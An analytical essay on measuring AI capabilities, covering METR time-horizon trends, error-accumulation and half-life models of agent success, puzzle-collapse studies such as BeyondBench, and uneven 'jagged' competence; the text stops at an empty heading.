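METR's update of 20 November 2026 added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated the capabilities of public models that could speed up AI research. Models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

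Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but the results then depend more on estimated human times. In METR's earlier set, 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If the same holds for a task estimated at 100 hours, the true time could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 400 hours. Over many tasks, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, but a consistent bias in estimates for long projects would remain. Such a bias is hard to check for because few people will spend weeks on a test task.

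Changing the tasks can also change the measured rate of progress. Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising a later one made the trend line steeper.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
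| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely tests the change, because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models. In the other two rows, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which it describes as a natural consequence of having no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

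The differences between the rows compound quickly. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. A two-year forecast therefore depends more on which period the forecaster uses for the trend than on the latest model's exact horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time holds up better than METR's other result when the human times contain errors, but that finding doesn't cover a change in the kind of task.

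### Estimating a horizon without measuring it

METR doesn't test every model, and its results can arrive long after a model's release. Forecasters sometimes estimate the missing results from a general capability index, usually Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. They work out how index scores relate to measured time horizons in models that have both, then convert a new model's score into an estimated time horizon in hours.

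Among the models METR has tested, an increase of about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If a model's index score is *d* points higher than that of a model with a known horizon, the estimate is

new horizon = known horizon × 2^(*d* / 5)

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. If the horizon doubles every five points, a model 15 points above it would have an estimated horizon of 4 × 2³, or 32 hours. The estimate is very sensitive to the number of points per doubling. With seven points it would be about 18 hours, and with four, about 54.

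The conversion also assumes that the old relationship still holds for the new model. This could fail if developers have improved models mainly at something, such as mathematics, that raises the index without helping much on long software tasks. It could also fail beyond the longest tasks METR has measured, where nobody knows how difficulty rises with human time. Another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would make the converted estimate too low, and a steep stretch would make it too high.

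Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion with Anthropic's internal index and estimated that the most capable available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam objects that such estimates greatly exceed what OpenAI and Google report from their own research work. This is a good reason not to treat 30 hours as a measure of what a model can do in an office, but it doesn't show that the conversion is wrong, because the conversion is meant to predict results on METR's tasks, which are tidier than office work. To test the conversion, a forecaster would have to publish an estimate before METR measures the same model.

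An index is also useful for checking a surprising measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos was not far above the trend on Epoch AI's index, despite the alarm over its position on METR's chart. If a model leaps ahead on one scale but stays on trend on a broader one, either it has improved mainly at the tasks in the first, or part of the leap is noise. Both explanations are quite likely close to METR's ceiling.

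### Objections to the chart

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, mainly objects that the chart does not address reliable performance at all. It is built on a 50% success rate, which he calls an arbitrary and low bar. He also rejects the idea that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because the same tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if the evaluator requires 80% or 95% success.

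METR also publishes 80% horizons. It has found that horizons grow similarly at 50% and 80% success, and it expects the same at higher success rates. The 50% mark has a statistical advantage because it doesn't depend on a model's rarest failures.

Marcus is right that the ceiling on task length matters less at 80%. If Mythos has an 80% horizon of four hours, that horizon is well within the range METR's tasks cover. But METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon varied more with the choice of curve. METR's expectation about higher success rates is also less well supported than its findings at 80%. Horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace only if the curve keeps its shape as models improve. A small rate of careless mistakes that doesn't fall with each new model could keep the 99% horizon short for years while the 50% horizon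 keeps doubling.

Witkin and Marcus both object to the tasks themselves. Witkin takes much of his case from METR's original paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. None involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have serious consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Marcus adds that the chart covers only software and leaves out the months-long projects that engineers oversee.

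METR agrees with its critics on most of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The longer and more open-ended tasks in the November update partly address the criticism.

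Witkin's conclusion is right as a response to people who read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers, but it goes too far as a criticism of the measurement. METR gives successive models largely the same tasks, so the chart can show that one model handles much longer software problems than another, even if the hours are off by a constant factor. It can't show how long a project a company could hand over to a model, or how much the best models differ near the top of the task set.

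Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from code interpreters, checking tools and better scaffolds rather than larger models. METR's horizons can't be used to separate these sources of gain, because METR tests a model and its scaffold together and often changes both. The distinction matters for forecasting the returns from building bigger models, but much less for assessing what the whole system can do, since an attacker or a customer can use the tools too.

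## Why success on moderate tasks may not carry over to harder ones

To predict how a model will do on tasks harder than any in the test set, an evaluator has to extend the success curve beyond the data. Whether that works depends on why success falls as tasks get harder. Longer tasks may give the model more chances to make a fatal mistake. Or the model may have a limited capacity for something the task requires, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and fail once the task exceeds that capacity. Harder tasks may also need skills that the moderate ones never tested.

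If mistakes accumulate at a steady rate, results on moderate tasks show how quickly success will fall on longer ones. If harder tasks exhaust a limited capacity, a model can score 100% almost up to the point where it fails everything. And if harder tasks need a new skill, results on moderate tasks don't show whether the model has it.

### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake fails the whole task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *p*ⁿ.

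The UK AI Security Institute has tested agents on a simulated computer network that requires 32 consecutive steps. An agent completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 runs in a later test. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, these results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, since 0.963³² is about 0.30 and 0.984³² is about 0.60.

A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubled the completion rate. The effect grows as *p* approaches 100%. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) is named for this effect, because gains on single steps can look small while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing quickly.

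Ten runs are too few to measure *p* well. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap, so chance could explain much of the apparent improvement. Applied to the later result, the formula gives a 36% chance of success on a similar 64-step task, but anything from 7% to 77% would be consistent with the data.

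The formula also ignores error correction. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, notices 80% of its mistakes, and can retry those steps once with the same chance of success. This raises its success rate per step to 97.2% and its chance of finishing a 32-step task from 3% to 40%, even though its first-try accuracy is unchanged. Newer models seem to recover better. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reviewed 63 failed runs, 31 of them by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

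Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues describe this effect in models whose own earlier errors remain in the text they are working from. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right for the first 50 steps and 97% after that, because small errors have built up in its notes. It would finish 61% of 50-step tasks, the same as a model whose accuracy stays at 99%. Constant 99% accuracy would give 37% success on 100-step tasks, but this model would finish only 13% of them.

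### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of accumulated error to METR's results. METR's tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord measured their length in human time. He assumed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of the work, where a minute means a minute of a person's time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

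*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by human completion time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. This is also its half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that can do a day's work therefore can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

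If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. The table compares the horizons this formula gives for GPT-5, based on its original 50% horizon of 137 minutes, with those from METR's logistic curve.

| | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
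|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 9% | 26% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 0.8% | 17% |

The two curves agree at 137 minutes. The half-life model predicts higher success rates on shorter tasks and much lower ones on longer tasks. On a 16-hour task, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 20.

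Ord also used the model to estimate how much longer high reliability would take. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another two years. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which would shorten the four years to a little over two. These estimates all assume that the half-life model is right.

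Ord compared the curves by eye and thought his half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one. He preferred his because it has only one adjustable number. But METR's measured 50% horizons were four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, while the half-life model predicts a ratio of about three. For GPT-5, the ratio was 5.5.

The results of METR's human testers departed from the model even more. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk of failure would give them about a 6% chance on a 12-hour task, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that METR had pooled people of different abilities, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person's risk were constant.

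In 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. If κ (kappa) is 1, this is the half-life model, and if κ is below 1, the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The AI values imply 80% horizons 3.5 to 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which fits METR's measurements much better than the half-life model does.

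### Does the risk really fall during a task?

Zhao shows that differences between tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind, so the curve cannot establish that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task. The agent might still become safer, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on the half of all tasks that suit it well, and 30 minutes on the other half. The risk of failure is constant throughout each task. The agent's average success at each length is as follows.

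| Human completion time | Actual average | Prediction from squaring the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 73% | |
| 1 hour | 59% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 22% |

The agent almost never completes the unsuitable kind of task when it is long, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the suitable kind, where its risk of failure was low from the start. Its success rate therefore falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts, and its risk of failure seems to drop as a task goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

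Zhao's result implies that if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a logistic curve is compatible with a risk that rises, falls or stays constant within each task. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the chance that two runs both succeed is the same as the chance that one run of a similar task twice as long succeeds. This also holds for averages over easy and hard tasks, as long as the runs are independent and the mixture of tasks is the same at each length.

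GPT-5's curve gives it a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 53% chance on a two-hour task. If the risk of failure stayed constant during a task, GPT-5 should succeed twice in a row on 53% of one-hour tasks. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, that figure would be 66%. A result above 53% would suggest that the risk rises during a task, and a result below 53% that it falls.

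When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of falling risk, and the five leading models in METR's original task set showed rising risk. For the enlarged set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of groups of four runs. Requiring all four to succeed shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, whereas constant risk would shorten it by a factor of four.

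These results contradict Ord's revised view, but they don't prove that agents deteriorate as they work. Another possible explanation, from Zhao, is that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty only loosely. This seems at least as likely, because near its horizon GPT-5 always solved some of METR's tasks and never solved others of similar length. Runs launched together can also share a fault, which makes their results agree more often and looks like rising risk, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches.

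*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the risk of failure rises over long runs, but its projections are hard to use. It reports an average success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, whereas eight independent steps at that rate would give 2%. Averaging very reliable agents with very unreliable ones could explain the discrepancy, but then the average would describe hardly any of them.

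Researchers need to test the same task at several lengths to separate a changing risk of failure from differences between tasks. They can do this with generated puzzles, whose length they can vary freely, but not with METR's tasks, which each have only one length.

### The dispute over collapsing puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, and the models often reasoned less on the hardest puzzles even though they had plenty of tokens left. Gradually accumulating mistakes do not obviously explain this pattern, and many readers took it as evidence that the models lacked a general method.

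Critics replied that the tests had caused the collapse. According to *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Lawsen, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as a credited co-author, blamed ambiguous instructions and solutions too long for the models to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a move takes about 12 tokens to write, so a ten-disk solution needs about 12,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 98,000, before the model has done any reasoning.

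Critics also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be near another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, so a model's failure to solve those versions isn't a mistake.

A model's success rate can drop suddenly on longer tasks even if the model gets no worse at each step, which is another reason to doubt that such a drop shows a lack of method. Utsho and colleagues apply the *p*ⁿ formula to the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The table shows the success rates for two models that never get worse at making a single move.

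| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The weaker model's success rate falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. Plotted against the number of moves, this is the same smooth decline as in the half-life model, though it looks like a collapse when plotted against the number of disks. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the success rate per move also fell. If it stayed constant, accumulated error is enough to explain the result.

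### Gradual and sudden declines in BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* addresses the main objections to the Apple tests. Srivastava and colleagues generated new problems for 44 tasks, used solvers to confirm that each had at least one solution, and accepted every correct answer. They left out any problem whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit. They tested 101 models, from very small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

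They found several patterns:

- In arithmetic and sorting, accuracy declined steadily as the lists got longer.
- In the Tower of Hanoi, most open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.
- In Sudoku, models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 grids but fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids.
- In graph colouring, where neighbouring points on a network need different colours, the open model GPT-OSS fell only from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40.
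- In puzzles where letters stand for digits, GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer.

The Tower of Hanoi result is the best evidence here that an ability has a limit. A model that solves 80% of five-disk puzzles should still solve about 64% of six-disk puzzles if its success rate per move stays the same. Complete failure at six disks means that the success rate per move dropped. The Sudoku result is weaker evidence because it jumps from a 4×4 grid to a 9×9 one, which has five times as many cells. Without results for sizes in between, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell suddenly or steadily.

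The letter puzzles show that a larger puzzle isn't always harder. Longer words add constraints, which may rule out wrong answers and make the search easier. An evaluator who assumed that word length measured difficulty would conclude that the model improved on hard tasks.

In failed runs on seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves, models trained for extended reasoning typically went wrong around move 89, compared with move 23 for other models. The reasoning models had followed the procedure correctly for many moves by then, so they did not lack the method altogether. They also tried to correct themselves, but Srivastava and colleagues report that these attempts usually introduced new errors.

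Srivastava and colleagues suggest that performance declines suddenly after about 0.7 × log₂(*c*) reasoning steps, where *c* is the number of tokens the model can handle at once. For a model that can handle 131,072 tokens, that is about 12 steps. Doubling the token limit would add less than one step. The formula describes a pattern across tasks that they had put on a common scale, so evaluators can't directly apply it as a limit on a new kind of work.

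Tools changed the results considerably. The table shows accuracy on the ten hardest tasks.

| Model | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.4% | 61.2% |

Without tools, GPT-5-nano scored less than half as much as GPT-5, but the two scored nearly the same when they had all the tools. A limit on how many intermediate results a model can track matters much less when a program can track them instead. The scores are averages over all puzzle sizes, so they don't show whether tools removed the sudden drops or only moved them to larger puzzles.

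In one of the study's headline comparisons, Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the hard tasks than the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B. But this comparison uses GPT-5's score with tools. The same table lists GPT-5 at 50.3% without tools, below GPT-OSS-120B at 59.4%.

Training also helped less on hard tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned five models on 66,000 of the benchmark's problems and tested them on new ones, accuracy rose by 27 to 38 points on easy and medium tasks but by 10 to 15 points on hard ones. This suggests that the hard tasks are difficult for reasons other than unfamiliarity, although a different kind of training might help more.

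### Nine puzzles at rising levels

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models without tools on nine kinds of puzzle. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The others were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average success was high at the first difficulty level and fell most sharply between the third and fourth.

The strongest models usually kept succeeding at higher levels, but the ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level six, while most others started failing at level three. But it failed at level four of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve a Rubik's Cube at level six. If each model had a single general capacity for long or complicated work, the ranking should have been more consistent.

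Utsho and colleagues interpret the sharp declines as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expected real algorithmic reasoning to deteriorate gradually and pattern matching to collapse. But under their own formula, a model that follows the correct algorithm with a small, constant error rate will also seem to collapse as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi, so a sharp decline is weak evidence of shortcuts.

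The paper's definition of a collapse threshold is also too loose. It places the threshold at the level where accuracy falls fastest, but every declining curve has such a point, even a very gradual one. The paper doesn't state how many puzzles each level contained, and if there were only a few, a steady decline could easily look like a sudden one.

The study also only partly answers the earlier objection about output limits. The researchers kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles grew, and they counted a run as a "collapse" if the model did not produce a complete, readable answer within that budget. Some collapses may therefore have happened because the model ran out of tokens. However, the researchers report that longer reasoning often ended in invalid answers, so a larger budget would probably not have prevented every collapse.

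Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro had any success at Sudoku. The other models failed at every level, including the easiest, but the test format may have caused some of these failures. The models had to return the grid as a single string of 81 characters, and any formatting error counted as failure. An evaluator would want to see results on the same puzzles with a more forgiving format before treating these failures as a limit on reasoning.

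### Sums, chains and counting

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the cause of failure by changing one feature of an algebra problem at a time. They tested Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 235B. Most of these models were small or old by the time the study appeared in April 2026, and the researchers don't mention letting them run code.

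In one test, seven models had to add up single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven scored 100% with up to 12 products. Their accuracy fell sharply between 20 and 30 products and was zero from 30 upward, even though the largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Errors accumulating at a constant rate per product can't explain why every model's success rate dropped to zero. Even if a model's true success rate with 12 products was only 80% and its perfect score was luck, it should still succeed 57% of the time with 30 products (0.8^(30/12)), so something must have changed as the sums got longer.

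Patil and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture limits how many intermediate results they can hold at once. That would explain why model size made no difference. But a feature of the test, such as a shared limit on answer length, could also give all seven models the same threshold. The researchers would need to rule this out and test stronger reasoning models before calling the limit architectural.

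GPT-4o Mini's accuracy fell even more sharply on chains of dependent calculations, from 100% on chains of up to four steps to zero on all longer ones. Patil and colleagues attribute failures on long chains to errors that compound from step to step, but compounding would lower a 95% success rate at four steps only to about 94% at five. GPT-4o Mini could also add up 12 products, which takes 23 operations. Complete failure at five operations is surprising enough that an evaluator should first check the problems and how the software read the answers.

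The researchers say that each level had 50 problems, which would make every score a multiple of 2%, yet they report scores such as 17% and 67%. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about whether Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3 coped better with deeply nested expressions. These models probably did go from perfect scores to zero within a short range, but the exact thresholds are less reliable.

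A change of method can remove a limit on what a model can do. In one counting test, models had to add the same number many times, as in 7 + 7 + 7. Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 repetitions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to 300, which the researchers attribute to its recognising the pattern and multiplying instead. Multiplying takes hardly more work for 300 repetitions than for 25, so the length of the sum measures difficulty for Llama but not for Haiku.

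### When harder tasks need different skills

A harder task is often a different kind of task. The "hard" problems in *BeyondBench* are puzzles such as Sudoku and logic grids, while the medium ones mostly ask the model to continue number sequences. In two pairs of models, the one that did better on the medium problems did not do better on the hard ones, which suggests that the hard problems require different skills, not just more of the same ones.

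| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, trained further on mathematics | 77.5% | 55.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5, no tools | 88.4% | 61.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, no tools | 91.7% | 64.4% | 41.4% |

The mathematics version of Qwen scores nine points higher than the general version on medium problems but 21 points lower on hard ones. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that its extra training improved its work with formulas and equations, while the puzzles require systematic search. Part of the drop comes from formatting, because the mathematics version did not use the requested answer format on about 22% of hard problems. But only 16% of its properly formatted answers were correct, even assuming that all its correct answers were in the right format.

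GPT-5-mini also does better than GPT-5 on easy and medium puzzles but worse on hard ones. An evaluator who saw only the easy and medium results would choose the wrong model for hard puzzles in both cases.

In the algebra tests, Llama 3 8B could add up as many separate products as the much larger models. But when the problem had just two branches with three operations inside each, its accuracy fell to 17%, while the other models still scored 100%. Testing it only on wide, shallow problems would not have revealed this failure on narrow, deep ones.

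This explanation is harder to test than the others, because any failure on a hard task could be due to a missing skill that nobody thought to measure. It becomes useful when an evaluator names the skill beforehand and tests it separately on short tasks. If a model can't search systematically in a small puzzle, the length of larger puzzles isn't needed to explain why it fails on them. If it can, the evaluator should consider accumulated error or exhausted capacity first. METR's reading of failed runs suggests testing how agents work when they must seek out information themselves or get no clear feedback, since they still struggled in those conditions. A short task with complete instructions doesn't test either, and a long project usually involves both.

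### Which declines an evaluator can extend

A gradual decline in success allows some extrapolation if the harder tasks are longer versions of the same work. An evaluator can test this by using results on shorter tasks to predict results already collected on longer ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of 10-step tasks and 81% of 20-step tasks. If its error rate per step stays constant, it should solve about 66% of 40-step tasks. If it scores close to that, the evaluator has a reasonable basis for predicting about 43% at 80 steps. If it solves only 40% of the 40-step tasks, its error rate has already risen and the 80-step prediction is too high.

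The distance beyond the tested range matters because curves that agree within that range can diverge outside it. The half-life model and the logistic curve for GPT-5 agree at 137 minutes but differ greatly at 16 hours. The steady declines in *BeyondBench* were closer to straight lines than to either curve, and a straight line eventually reaches zero, while the other two never do.

Evaluators can't predict a sudden decline from results below the threshold. In the addition test, scores were 100% at 2, 4, 8 and 12 products but zero at 30. Evaluators can find such a threshold only by testing larger problems. It applies only to the model and tools tested, and a code interpreter may shift it considerably. A safety evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a collapse in a test without tools as an upper limit on what the model can do. None of the three puzzle and algebra studies included the leading models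 of late 2026, so the thresholds they found are probably out of date.

If harder tasks need a new skill, extending the success curve to them isn't justified. The model may lack the skill and fail tasks that the trend predicts it will solve, or have the skill and solve them more easily than predicted. METR's tasks differ in both length and kind, so its success curve mixes the effects of both. Extending that curve to tasks twice as long requires a modest assumption, but extending it to a project of several months also assumes that the project requires no ability the shorter tasks left untested.

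## Uneven competence and the prediction of individual failures

A success curve gives a model one limit because it puts every task on a single scale of difficulty. That works only if the model's failures are mostly at the hard end of the scale. If a model solves problems that few experts can solve and fails others that most people find easy, no single point on a scale of human difficulty separates what it can do from what it can't. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence or jagged competence, a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

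*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the weak spots are hard to see in advance. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. Users could work around weak spots they knew about, so predicting the failures matters a lot.

### The search for a safe level of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which users could count on a right answer. The study tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open scientific project BLOOM. The questions covered addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, science, and text tasks such as alphabetising a patient's list of drugs. Each kind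 of question came in 15 wordings.

To put all the questions on one scale, the researchers asked people how likely a person was to get each one wrong. They used the answers to convert features such as the number of carried digits in a sum into a difficulty from 0 to 100. The sum 24427 + 7120 has a difficulty of about 35, meaning that respondents expected about 35% of people to get it wrong.

Models did worse as difficulty rose, so human expectations predicted the general trend. But the models also failed some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model correctly answered even 60% of the questions at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that errors were not improbable at any level of difficulty. The one exception in their data was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

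Newer models were also less likely to leave a question unanswered. Early models often produced nothing usable, so users could at least see that they had failed. Later ones gave plausible wrong answers, and were rarely much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones. In a second human study, people checked models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. They did better on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

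These results come from old models that had no tools and did no extended reasoning. A code interpreter alone would remove most of the addition errors. Later studies test the same claim with different questions, so they do not repeat the original experiment.

### Later tests

Some apparent failures on easy questions come from errors in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected or removed faulty questions in samples from fifteen older benchmarks, then tested the leading models of January 2025. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent failures.

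On most of the corrected benchmarks, every model still made at least one real error. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. On one pattern of question that asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

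*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures human difficulty better. It uses 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, with official figures for how many of the hundreds of thousands of candidates got each one wrong. The table shows three models' scores with little or no reasoning and with extended reasoning.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | Extended reasoning | Wrong answers with extended reasoning |
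|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3% | 87.6% | 42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 93.2% | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.4% | 99.4% | 2 |

Of these questions, 148 were solved by at least half of the candidates. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made only two errors in total, so it must have solved at least 146 of them. At least for this one model on this one kind of question, that is close to the safe region that Zhou and colleagues couldn't find.

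When a model makes more mistakes, its total score doesn't show which questions it got wrong. Park and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy but very different failures. One model in such a pair mostly failed questions that people also found hard, while the other solved the hardest questions and failed easier ones. Extra reasoning sometimes caused failures on easier questions by turning a right answer into a wrong one.

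The candidates' error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy without extended reasoning, and 18% with it. Part of this drop may be a ceiling effect, because strong models get most questions right, which leaves little variation to explain.

Word puzzles show the mismatch in both directions. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for its success when they inspected these puzzles. With only three judgments per puzzle, some of the 43 may not be very hard for people. Models still generally did better on puzzles that more people solved.

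*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "toon" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time, although the words were clearly in their vocabulary. All three words repeat a letter, which may help explain the failures.

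How well human difficulty predicts a model's failures can also depend on the form of the input. *FriendBench* (2026) asked people and 26 models to judge how familiar two people were with each other. When the human judges and the models had audio, the pairs that people found difficult were usually difficult for the models too, but with text alone the relationship was marginal. A human difficulty scale validated on one kind of input therefore may not work on another.

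### Where the weak spots come from

A large model is too complicated for researchers to know which intermediate results it needs for a task and whether it computes them, so *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* used a small network and an artificial task. The network had to predict the next board in a series. The next board depended on a sum calculated from the current board and on a hidden setting carried over from earlier boards. By learning to predict boards, the network learned to calculate the sum only unevenly, and this unevenness explained part of its failures at prediction.

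If large models learn in a similar way, a gap in an intermediate skill could cause scattered failures in every task that relies on it. Those tasks might have nothing in common that a person would notice. The experiment is too small to show that this happens in large models.

Small changes in wording can also reveal weaknesses. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a score that requires success on all ten similar versions of an instruction. On instructions about answer length in words, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4% of the time, it would have passed all ten 66% of the time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in a few instructions, which makes them easier to find by testing variants.

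### GPT-6.2 Astra

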